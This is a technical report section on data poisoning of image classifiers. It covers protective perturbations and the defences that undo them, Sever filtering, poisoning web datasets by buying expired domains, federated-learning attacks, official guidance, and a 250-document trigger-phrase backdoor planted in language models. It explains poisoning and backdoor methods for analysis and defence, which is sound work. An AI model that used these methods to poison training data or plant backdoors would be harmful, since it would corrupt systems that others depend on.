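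For someone who perturbs a whole dataset, a frozen extractor is harder to mislead. The head never sees the perturbation δ itself, only its effect on the features. For a small δ, this is approximately

φ(x + δ) − φ(x) ≈ J δ,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Suppose one feature is the average of four neighbouring pixels. A perturbation of +8, −8, +8 and −8 leaves this average unchanged, so a head that relies on it can't use the pattern as a shortcut. Adding 8 to all four pixels does change the feature, but the change has to compete with natural differences in brightness between pictures. A pattern that works well on a network trained from scratch may therefore be nearly invisible to the head.

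Noise crafted on the extractor could get around this, because the attacker would know J and could choose changes with a large effect on the features. The surrogate would then matter far more than in the *APBench* results, where the victims learn their features from the perturbed images and can adapt those features to any pattern in the images.

Fine-tuning all the layers lies between the two cases. The network starts with features that already distinguish many objects, so the pattern is no longer much easier to learn than the object. But the weights can still change to detect the pattern, especially with a large learning rate or many epochs. If the shortcut account is right, accuracy should fall less after brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate than after training from scratch, and it should fall further as fine-tuning continues. Images that reduce a randomly initialised ResNet-18 to chance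 accuracy may therefore still be useful for fine-tuning a pretrained network.

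## What happens to the losses when the training procedure changes

Saving the images as low-quality JPEG files before training undoes most of the damage from perturbing every image. On CIFAR-10, this raises ResNet-18's accuracy to about 80% for eleven of thirteen published perturbations, compared with 9% to 31% under standard training. The large losses from perturbing the whole set therefore depend on the victim taking no precautions. Adding poisoned images to a clean set does less damage, but the filters tested against this attack undo a smaller share of it.

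### How a trainer can remove a shortcut

A trainer can erase the faint pattern that serves as the shortcut, or make it unreliable during training.

Adversarial training makes it unreliable. Before each weight update, the trainer changes every image in the batch so as to raise the network's loss, then trains on the changed versions. Write δ for the protector's perturbation and a for the trainer's own. The trainer looks for the weights w that

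minimise the average of max L(x + δ + a, y; w), where the maximum is over all a with |a| ≤ 8/255.

If δ also stays within 8/255, then a can equal −δ, which removes the pattern from the image. A network that relies on the pattern does badly on such images, so training favours features that a change this small can't hide. The network also stops using real features of objects that are as faint as the pattern. The recipe described in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) uses ten steps of 1.6/255 to find a. Each step needs its own gradient, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

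JPEG compression erases the pattern instead. It represents each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. At quality 10, a very low setting, the standard steps for brightness range from 50 to 255. A perturbation of ±8 at every pixel has a Euclidean length of 8 × √64 = 64 within a block. If it is spread evenly over the 64 waves, it changes each strength by about 8, which is usually too little to change the rounded value.

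Greyscale conversion replaces a pixel's three colour values with one weighted average, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. A pattern that adds 8 to red and subtracts 4 from green almost disappears, because it changes this average by only 0.04, but a pattern that changes all three colours equally remains. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) proposed compression and greyscale conversion together in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*.

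*Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao et al., 2023) introduced UEraser, which uses much stronger augmentation than the usual crops and mirroring. It distorts brightness and colour in cloud-like patches, swaps colour channels and applies randomly chosen standard edits. The trainer makes several versions of each image, five by default, and trains on the one with the highest loss. A version that the network still classifies easily probably retains the shortcut, so the version with the highest loss is the most likely to have lost it.

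Purification rebuilds the image with a generative model. AVATAR, from *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), adds random noise to mask the perturbation and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into plausible clean ones. In some tests, the diffusion model was trained on clean CIFAR-10, the data that the perturbation is supposed to keep from the trainer. But *The Devil's Advocate* also reports success with a model trained on downsized ImageNet images, even when different classes of CIFAR-10 carried different kinds of perturbation.

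Orthogonal projection tests the shortcut account more directly. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the perturbed images, removes from every image the directions that the classifier uses, and trains the network on what remains. This should work well against linear patterns and badly against others.

Early stopping can end training before the network comes to rely mainly on the shortcut. But even in the favourable case mentioned earlier, accuracy peaked at 57.30%, far below what compression usually achieves.

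### Accuracy before and after

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tested thirteen perturbations against seven countermeasures, running each combination three times. The table gives ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ten of the perturbations. Its error-maximising noise is the class-targeted version, and its diffusion method is ECLIPSE.

| Perturbation | Standard training | Adversarial training | UEraser | Greyscale | JPEG | Diffusion |
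|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.26% | 69.72% | 82.08% | 89.09% | 78.91% | 82.07% |
| Robust error-minimising | 25.81% | 59.12% | 43.34% | 66.16% | 80.99% | 82.05% |
| Stable error-minimising | 15.94% | 32.43% | 39.29% | 31.94% | 81.58% | 85.82% |
| Error-maximising | 31.41% | 82.81% | 66.46% | 20.99% | 81.32% | 86.33% |
| Self-ensemble | 9.42% | 62.51% | 22.79% | 9.66% | 81.12% | 82.59% |
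| Linearly separable | 22.73% | 81.19% | 85.93% | 67.83% | 79.50% | 84.58% |
| Autoregressive | 11.68% | 83.80% | 45.83% | 38.87% | 81.33% | 87.16% |
| One Pixel Shortcut | 25.32% | 40.28% | 46.55% | 27.33% | 80.87% | 61.47% |
| CUDA | 25.48% | 49.32% | 40.78% | 22.89% | 43.31% | 34.18% |
| Dual-branch (DUNE) | 13.26% | 24.96% | 19.55% | 10.18% | 28.88% | 57.49% |

Compression works about equally well against every perturbation except CUDA and DUNE, while the effectiveness of the other methods varies much more with the perturbation. For example, greyscale conversion nearly defeats error-minimising noise but does nothing against self-ensemble noise.

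A trainer can try all seven countermeasures and keep the best. This gives more than 80% accuracy for eleven of the thirteen perturbations, 72.02% for CUDA and 57.49% for DUNE. Choosing the best requires some clean labelled images, but 100 are enough to easily tell a network with 80% accuracy from one with 40%, since the standard error of the measured accuracy is then 4 to 5 points.

The countermeasure itself causes part of the remaining loss. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, compressing clean CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy from 94.59% to 85.15%, and converting them to greyscale lowered it to 92.97%. The accuracy of about 80% on compressed perturbed images is therefore only about five points below that on compressed clean ones. Adversarial training also limits accuracy. The highest it reached for any of the thirteen perturbations was 84.72%, so autoregressive noise, with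 an accuracy of 83.80%, has almost no remaining effect.

Orthogonal projection, which gives further evidence about shortcuts, brought accuracy to 89.73% for linearly separable patterns but to only 29.45% for autoregressive noise, as expected. Accuracy was 46.35% for error-maximising noise, although Yu and colleagues had found that a linear classifier could perfectly separate the class-targeted version. Removing the linear pattern evidently leaves the misleading features of other classes in place.

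The UEraser column probably understates how much accuracy the method can recover. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) reports 89.36% for autoregressive noise and 89.74% for self-ensemble noise with the UEraser implementation from *APBench*, compared with 45.83% and 22.79% in the table. Dang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, while Xianlong Wang and colleagues list 80 epochs at a learning rate ten times as high. If this explains the gap, longer training at a lower learning rate can recover far more accuracy than the table shows. Training length may also affect how much accuracy UEraser loses on clean images. Clean-image accuracy with UEraser was 79.88% in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* and 91.93% in the 200-epoch runs.

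*APBench* concludes that existing perturbations are inadequate for protecting privacy. The results above support this conclusion for perturbations within the usual pixel bound.

### Perturbations designed to resist adversarial training

Robust error-minimising noise was an early reply. Its designers include the trainer's opponent in their own calculation and choose δ to minimise

max L(x + δ + a, y; w) over all a within the opponent's bound.

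The noise then has to keep the loss low even after the worst change, a, that the trainer can make. This can succeed only if the trainer has a smaller bound than the protector or fails to find that change, since an equally strong trainer could cancel the noise by choosing a = −δ. In the table, adversarial training recovers 59.12% accuracy with this noise and 69.72% with the original kind, so the noise resists the countermeasure it targets by only about ten points. Compression still recovers 80.99%.

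Stable error-minimising noise, a 2024 refinement, limited an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to 32.43% accuracy, but ResNet-18 was also the surrogate used to craft the noise. When Xianlong Wang and colleagues trained a VGG19 in the same way, it reached 65.03%, so someone training a model could overcome much of the protection by choosing another network. *Re-Thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Fang et al., 2024) reports a further drop of up to about 30% in the accuracy of adversarially trained networks, compared with earlier methods.

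### Larger changes that survive compression

The imperfect-restoration attack, which has no pixel bound, remains more effective under a range of countermeasures. Yi Huang and colleagues report accuracy of 32.21% after adversarial training, 26.55% with UEraser and 54.78% with AVATAR. With COIN, which applies random transformations to counter class-specific filters, accuracy was 53.32%, compared with 71.90% on CUDA images.

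DUNE, the dual-branch method, adds two perturbations to each image:

1. Within the usual bound of 8/255, it changes the pixels so that five pretrained networks classify the image as the class three places further down the list.
2. It shifts the red, green and blue values of all images in a class by three constant amounts. A search procedure chooses these amounts, again so that the networks see the wrong class.

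Xianlong Wang and colleagues also tested each part separately. All the versions in the following table use the five networks.

| Version | Standard training | Adversarial training | Greyscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise only | 12.77% | 77.50% | 9.82% | 80.65% |
| Colour shift only | 20.70% | 28.96% | 64.44% | 31.93% |
| Both | 12.54% | 24.41% | 11.85% | 31.18% |

The pixel noise alone barely withstands compression or adversarial training, so the resistance to both comes from the colour shift. Compression preserves this shift well because adding a constant c to a whole block changes only the strength of the flat wave. That strength changes by 8c, so even a moderate shift reaches the next rounding step.

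Xianlong Wang and colleagues control the colour shift only through scores of how similar the new image looks to the original, so it can exceed the 8/255 limit. A larger shift may be unavoidable, because by the rough calculation given earlier, brightening every picture in a class by 8/255 moves the class only about 0.3 standard deviations, far too little for a reliable shortcut. Shifting the colours by different amounts helps, because the balance between colours presumably varies less from picture to picture than brightness does. Even so, DUNE, like CUDA and the imperfect-restoration attack, resists countermeasures by making changes that fall outside the limits of other methods.

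The trainer can also remove a constant shift by subtracting each colour channel's average within each picture, except where pixels have reached the end of their range. Xianlong Wang and colleagues combined this kind of normalisation with JPEG compression and recovered 67.97% accuracy, compared with 28.88% from compression alone. The same combination gave 79% to 82% for six other perturbations.

On 100 classes of ImageNet, UEraser alone raised accuracy after training on DUNE images from 6.78% to 49.22%, close to its result for ordinary error-minimising noise (53.40%). DUNE's strong resistance to UEraser on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't carry over to larger images.

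### The Bayes-error method

Ruihan Zhang and colleagues tried to make the images themselves ambiguous. The Bayes error of a classification problem is the error rate of the best possible classifier,

average over x of 1 − max p(c | x),

where p(c | x) is the probability that image x belongs to class c and the maximum is over the classes. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, the estimate comes from comparing images with one another. Every other image votes for its own label, with more weight the closer its features are to those of x. The method then changes the pixels, within 8/255, to raise the estimated error. On CIFAR-10 the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

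The word "provably" in the title refers only to a proof that the procedure, with small enough steps, never lowers the estimated Bayes error. This error concerns the perturbed images, while the protector cares about accuracy on clean ones. The random labels discussed earlier show that a high Bayes error can coexist with high clean accuracy. A set with 80% random labels has a Bayes error of 72%, yet an ideal learner could still classify clean test images perfectly.

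The experiments are therefore more informative than the proof. Standard training on the perturbed images gave 28.12% accuracy, a smaller loss than most other methods cause. Training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16%, and adding the other half in perturbed form lowered this to 69.68%. When the other half was perturbed with error-minimising noise instead, accuracy rose to 92.51%. The drop to 69.68% contradicts the usual finding that perturbed images are harmless when many clean ones remain, and it would matter a great deal to photographers if other laboratories confirmed it. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) makes a similar claim for a method that matches network parameters, and describes adding clean data as the most direct countermeasure. A trainer who can tell which images are clean could still discard the rest and get 91.16%.

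Under adversarial training, the network reached 74.5% accuracy, which Ruihan Zhang and colleagues describe as 21.5% lower than training on the original images. The baseline was almost certainly not adversarially trained. It would be 96.0% if the difference is in percentage points, or 94.9% if it is a relative fall, which is how the same paper reports other losses. Both figures are close to the 95.12% that standard training gave on clean images, whereas an adversarially trained ResNet-18 typically reaches the low to middle 80s on CIFAR-10.

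With a baseline of 85%, the perturbation would account for about 10 points of the gap and adversarial training itself for another 10. The 74.5% accuracy is also higher than the 69.72% in the earlier table for error-minimising noise, which was not designed to resist adversarial training. The two laboratories may have used different settings, but these results give no sign that the perturbation is unusually resistant.

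### Learning the augmentation from the protected images

UEraser uses a fixed set of three operations. Dang and colleagues proposed gradient-based adversarial augmentation (GAA), which chooses from up to 18 and adapts its choice to the protected images:

1. Train a surrogate ResNet-18 on the protected images until it relies on their shortcut.
2. Keep the surrogate fixed and learn a sequence of image operations, such as shearing, blurring or colour changes, that raises its loss. Penalties discourage operations that change the picture too much.
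3. Train a new network on images altered in this way. For the first 50 epochs, use the version of each image with the highest loss. For the remaining 150, use one random version.

In step 2, each stage blends the results of all candidate operations, with adjustable weights. The trainer can then calculate how the loss changes with each weight instead of testing combinations one by one. As a control, Dang and colleagues also chose operations at random from the same set. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, with operations learned only from error-minimising noise.

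| Training images | GAA | Random choice | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.57% | 94.78% | 91.93% |
| Error-minimising | 80.00% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| Autoregressive | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |
| Neural tangent generalisation | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| Self-ensemble | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| Error-maximising | 80.00% | 77.29% | 88.39% |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |

(The GAA and random results are identical for error-minimising and error-maximising noise, to the hundredth, which may be a copying mistake.)

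UEraser beats GAA on all six kinds of perturbed images, so GAA's larger search hasn't yet produced better results. Operations learned from one kind of noise can also be nearly useless against another, as the result for autoregressive noise shows. GAA's main advantage is that it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images, which would suit a trainer who doesn't know whether a collection contains perturbed images.

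Dang and colleagues then repeated the search on images with neural tangent generalisation noise. The search raised accuracy from 54.95% to 85.88%, while random choice raised it to 80.28%. Part of the gain may come from greyscale conversion, which was not available in the first search. On a ResNet-50 trained with error-minimising noise, GAA and random choice gave almost the same accuracy, 83.09% and 83.21%.

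### Filtering added images

None of these methods was designed for an attacker who adds a few strongly altered images to a clean set. The natural defence against this attack is to find and remove the poisoned images, which is possible because most of the data are clean.

Sever, a filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for training points with unusual gradients. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on point i and ḡ the average over all points. Sever finds the direction v along which the gradients vary most, gives each point the score

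((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)²

and removes the points with the highest scores. This should work well against gradient cancelling at a low poison ratio, where the poison needs much longer gradients than the clean images and so stands out. At a 100% ratio the two need only be equally long.

The Waterloo group tested its own attack against Sever on MNIST. The table gives the small convolutional network's accuracy loss in percentage points. "Clipped" means the poisoned images stay within the range of the clean ones.

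| Poison ratio | No filter | Sever | Clipped, no filter | Clipped, Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |
| 100% | 23.80 | 21.05 | 13.32 | 12.51 |

At a poisoning rate of 3%, Sever removes 42% of the accuracy loss from unclipped poison but only 26% of the loss from clipped poison. At 100%, it removes 12% and 6%, respectively. The filter works best against small amounts of extreme data, as the gradient condition suggests. Checking the range of pixel values is much simpler and reduces the loss at 3% almost as much as Sever does.

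The test favours the victim in two ways. The filter removes as many points as the attacker added, a number that a real victim wouldn't know, and the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection. An attacker who expected Sever could keep the poison's gradients below some limit, though this would probably weaken the attack.

Two other defences helped less. Removing points with a high estimated influence on the model reduced the accuracy loss at 3% poison from 9.55 to 8.57 points. MaxUp, which trains on the worst of several randomly perturbed copies of each image, reduced it only to 9.39. MaxUp uses much the same idea as UEraser, although its random changes may be milder. Its effect here is small, probably because gradient cancelling doesn't depend on a faint pattern that augmentation could destroy. Deep Partition Aggregation doesn't need to identify the poison, but it lowers accuracy on clean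 data.

### Fixed perturbations and later trainers

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes how changes in training can defeat tools that perturb portraits before people post them, which are meant to spoil face-recognition systems later trained on those portraits. A trainer with access to such a tool can use it to perturb other faces and teach a network to ignore the changes. A trainer who knows nothing about the tool can keep the pictures and wait for a better network. The owner can use an improved tool on new pictures, but can't change copies that someone has already collected.

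Outside face recognition, error-minimising noise reduced ResNet-18 to about 20% accuracy in 2021. Two years later, *Image Shortcut Squeezing* recommended greyscale conversion, which recovers 89.09% accuracy from the same kind of noise. GAA's second search shows the trainer's advantage more directly, because it derives a countermeasure from the protected images themselves. In their survey of protective perturbations, Zhang and colleagues likewise report that claims of protection fail most often against informed adversaries, and that most methods have been tested only against fixed or weakly adaptive ones.

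Testing a perturbation against current countermeasures can't establish that it will protect pictures against future ones, although the argument doesn't prove that every perturbation will fail. This matters most for pictures that remain sensitive for years. A photographer selling pictures of last night's football match may need only a few days of protection.

*Beyond Full Poisoning* replies that countermeasures require additional resources, so perturbations make private data harder to use even if they don't make it useless. Adversarial training does take about eleven times as much computation, which would be a serious obstacle for a large model. Dang and colleagues say that UEraser raises the training time for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 30 to 200 epochs. But a trainer will choose the least demanding method that works. Compressing a picture takes a tiny fraction of a second, and the trainer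 has to do it only once. Protecting pictures takes the owner time too. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* points out that owners have to process new pictures promptly, since clean ones weaken the protection, and some perturbations take hours to generate.

The stronger version of the reply is that perturbing the images still makes them less valuable as training data. After compression, 50,000 perturbed CIFAR-10 images give about 80% accuracy. In the controls described earlier, 5,000 clean images gave 82.30% in one laboratory and 10,000 gave 80.04% in another. For a trainer who uses compression, the perturbed collection is therefore worth roughly as much as a clean one a tenth to a fifth of its size. A company that only needs pictures of dogs and lorries may decide to license clean ones or look elsewhere. This is less help to someone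 who doesn't want a system to recognise her face, because whoever trains it can't replace her pictures with clean pictures of other people, and may find 80% accuracy good enough.

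## Evidence from real datasets and deployed systems

Experiments usually give the attacker control over far more of the training data than anyone has shown to be cheap in practice. An outsider could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in some of the largest public datasets for $60 a year. The attacks that lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5 to 14 points used about 3% of the training images, 300 times that share. In the experiments that reduced the model to guessing with images prepared in advance, the attacker altered every training image.

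### Buying expired web domains

A dataset with hundreds of millions of images is awkward to distribute as files, partly for legal reasons. Its compilers instead publish a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images from those addresses. When a domain on the list expires, whoever registers it next can put any image at the old address, and the list will still pair it with the old caption. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and a later user see different images at the same address.

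They looked up every domain in ten datasets, checked which of the expired ones were for sale, and ranked those by the number of images per dollar. The table shows five of the datasets, and its last two columns convert the shares into numbers of images. An attacker who replaces images must replace 2.9% of the dataset to match a 3% poison ratio.

| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images that $1,000 buys | Images needed to match a 3% ratio |
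|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 | 21.8 million |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 | 11.9 million |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,400 | 350,000 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,420 | 76,000 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 | 2,900 |

The shares of each dataset that can be bought are lower bounds. The range given in the paper's text, 0.02% to 0.79% for its ten datasets, probably comes from an earlier round of prices. The $60 budget buys about 40,800 images in LAION-400M or 74,700 in COYO-700M, roughly a tenth of a cent per image.

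An attacker with more money would soon run out of expired domains to buy. Together, these domains held about a quarter of the images needed to match a 3% poisoning ratio in LAION-400M, and about half in COYO-700M. Only the three oldest datasets, all of faces, had more than 2.9% of their images on expired domains. Some expired domains may also belong to speculators, and buying from them is often expensive and slow.

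None of the experiments described so far measured general accuracy at a share as small as 0.05%. The closest tested gradient cancelling on MNIST at a 0.8% ratio, where the small convolutional network lost 2.77 points. If the loss shrinks in proportion below that, accuracy would fall by about 0.17 points at a 0.05% share, or 17 more mistakes in 10,000 test images. The cancelling condition also suggests a small effect. At a 0.05% share, the poisoned images' average gradient has to be 1,999 times as long as the clean one, compared with 33 times at a 3% ratio, and the range of valid pixel values limits its length. The attacker could aim for weights closer to the clean ones, which need a shorter gradient, but those would presumably do less damage.

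In other respects, split-view poisoning gives the attacker much of what the laboratory attacks assume. The list of image addresses is public, so the attacker can download nearly all of the victim's clean data. They can also replace a picture entirely, with no limit on how much the pixels change. Putting a picture of a cat at an address with the caption "dog" has the same effect as flipping a label.

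The attacker can also choose domains by caption to concentrate the poison on one subject. Concentrating the poison worked in the CIFAR-10 experiment with perturbed birds, but that attacker controlled every bird picture. Someone who buys expired domains will rarely control all the pictures of a common subject.

Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions. Their attack was targeted, meaning it aimed to make the model give one chosen picture the label the attacker wanted, and it succeeded 60% of the time. This result shows that poisoning a tiny share of a dataset can do harm, but it isn't evidence of a general loss of accuracy.

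Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Dataset compilers can prevent the attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The user's software discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. But websites also resize and re-encode pictures for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Checking hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, while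 an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of only about 2,600. For a user who cares only about general accuracy, the check could easily do more harm than the attack. It makes more sense against targeted attacks, which need far fewer images.

The same paper describes a way to poison a larger share of Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article just before the snapshot, which preserves the change even if an editor soon reverses it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, although they expect editing limits and blocked accounts to keep a real attacker well below that. The estimate is for articles, which are mostly used to train language models. Some image datasets also list pictures from Wikipedia, but there is no corresponding estimate for those.

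### Federated learning with compromised devices

In federated learning, the attacker controls devices instead of web addresses. A server sends the current network to randomly selected devices, such as phones. Each device trains the network briefly on its own data and returns the change in the weights, and the server adds the average change to the shared network. An attacker can put bad data on some devices, which is data poisoning, or break into them and return any weight change they choose, which researchers call model poisoning. Model poisoning is outside the scope of this report, but it shows the most harm a participant can do.

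Earlier research on indiscriminate attacks commonly assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and at most 0.01% for model poisoning. For Google's keyboard app, which has about a billion installations, those shares are a million phones and 100,000 phones. At the paper's price of about $25 per device, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, not including the cost of breaking into them. An attacker with access to that many phones could also make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords.

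These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such systems, so they were well placed to judge but also had a conflict of interest.

They used two image datasets. FEMNIST contains 671,585 handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, which they divided among 34,000 simulated devices. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000. With a server that simply averages all contributions, their introduction reports these results:

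| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |

The FEMNIST losses are therefore 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning. But the same paper's results section gives about 5 and about 2 points, so neither pair is reliable. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% of 1,000 devices is one device and 0.01% is a tenth of one, so the researchers must have approximated the smaller share.

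The data-poisoning figures are also based on large amounts of bad data. Each compromised device held 20,000 mislabelled images for FEMNIST or 50,000 for CIFAR-10, about a thousand times the average for an honest device. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a hundred times the average a realistic maximum, and they report negligible accuracy losses at that size even when the attacker controls 10% of the devices.

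The model-poisoning figures probably understate the danger to a large system that uses plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy the network reaches in any round. Their attacker multiplies the harmful change by an enormous number, so the network stops learning as soon as the server selects one compromised device. The reported accuracy therefore mostly reflects how much the network had learned before then. On FEMNIST, the server selected 50 devices per round for 500 rounds. With 0.01% of devices compromised, it would select a compromised one about every 200 rounds. A real system may select up to 5,000 devices per round, and would select a compromised one within two or three rounds on average.

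The server can prevent this by setting a maximum length for each device's contribution and shrinking any that exceed it. With 50 devices in a round, one compromised device can shift the average by at most a fiftieth of that length. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that this limit kept losses below 1 point on both image datasets, even with 1% of devices compromised. In a run of 5,000 rounds with model poisoning on 0.1% of devices, the loss stayed below 5 points.

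Two later papers respond to this work or to its assumptions. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) agrees that attackers can't afford to compromise a large share of genuine devices, and considers registering fake ones more realistic. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed for the numbers of devices and attackers found in real systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that companies already block fake accounts, and argue that a company that can't should fix that before using federated learning. How well the 0.1% limit holds therefore depends largely on how hard it is to register a fake device.

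### Recorded cases of poisoning

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, because the attacker needs some control over training. It lists three documented cases:

- In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, so that other malicious emails would get through.
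- Someone submitted many similar samples of a family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and caused it to misclassify that family.

None of these systems was an image classifier, and NIST gives no figure for accuracy loss in any of them. All three kept learning from new data after release, so the attackers could feed them material directly. Attackers can't reach a classifier that way if a company trains it once on a fixed collection.

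Carlini and colleagues looked for real split-view attacks in two image datasets by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In the first dataset they found one such domain, whose new owner returned an advertisement for every image request. In the second, LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed at least slightly since the dataset's release. They checked a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and none appeared malicious.

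Neither NIST's examples nor this search includes a deployed image classifier that lost general accuracy through poisoning. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because NIST's list isn't meant to be complete and the search covered only two datasets, one method of attack and the period up to August 2022. A company that noticed such an attack might also prefer not to disclose it.

Some attacks could go unnoticed. NIST says that availability poisoning is usually detectable from standard performance measures because it causes a large drop in accuracy, but the realistic attacks above cause small drops. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a company whose classifier could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches 78% to 82% instead. Without a clean run for comparison, the company would assume that this was the best it could achieve. The researchers consider such a loss large enough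 to give a competitor an advantage.

### What official bodies recommend

NIST's account of availability poisoning is broadly consistent with the experiments. NIST says that flipping labels may require a large percentage of poisoned examples, and that optimisation-based attacks may require access to the model and the training data. In federated learning, it says, attacks on general accuracy have worked but usually require the attacker to control a large percentage of the participants. It recommends filtering the training data and training in ways that limit the influence of a few bad examples, such as by having several models vote.

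*AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls split-view poisoning of web data a viable threat from attackers with few resources. It cites prices of $60 to $1,000, but these come from the 2023 research, so the guidance is not independent evidence that the attack is practical. It doesn't estimate how much accuracy a victim would lose. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance.

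The guidance recommends hashes for every image, digital signatures for datasets, and regular checks by the people who compile them. It also advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data themselves to avoid it. These measures protect against tampering after someone has recorded a version as trustworthy, but not if the images were already poisoned by then.

Some of its other advice is less convincing for indiscriminate attacks. It suggests adding clean data until the poisoned examples are heavily outnumbered, which works when the poison consists of ordinary mislabelled images. In the Waterloo experiments, however, cutting the poison ratio from 100% to 10% reduced ResNet-18's accuracy loss by only about 2 points. The guidance also suggests that a sudden change in a model's performance probably means an attack and a gradual one means the data have drifted. This is reasonable for a system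 that retrains regularly, but a classifier trained on poisoned images from the start has no earlier performance to compare with. An attacker who adds a little poison before each retraining could also make the decline look like drift.

### Claims about 1% and 250 documents

Work on image classifiers gives some support to the popular claim that corrupting 1% of the training data is enough to ruin a model. Bouaziz and colleagues reduced the accuracy of networks on CIFAR-10 to chance with that share, but their attacker needed access to the weights at every training step. Popular accounts sometimes give a figure as low as 250 documents, but most claims about very small shares concern other kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues, for example, cite earlier attacks that needed only 0.001% of the data, and these planted backdoors or changed the label given to a chosen picture.

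The number 250 comes from an experiment on language models that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. The 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a particular phrase. About the same number worked for models of very different sizes, although the larger ones trained on much more clean text. The experiment did not measure a general loss of accuracy, and the models behaved normally without the phrase.

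The difference between the two goals probably explains why so few documents were enough. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on clean text does little to remove the model's response to it. An indiscriminate attacker has to change the model's answers to ordinary inputs, and every clean example of those inputs works against the attack. There is therefore no good reason to expect 250 poisoned images to greatly reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained on millions.

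Artists use Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, to alter their pictures before posting them, so that image generators trained on those pictures learn false associations and, for example, draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. Nightshade is sometimes cited as proof that poisoning images works in practice, but it targets a generator's response to particular words and was not designed to lower a classifier's general accuracy.
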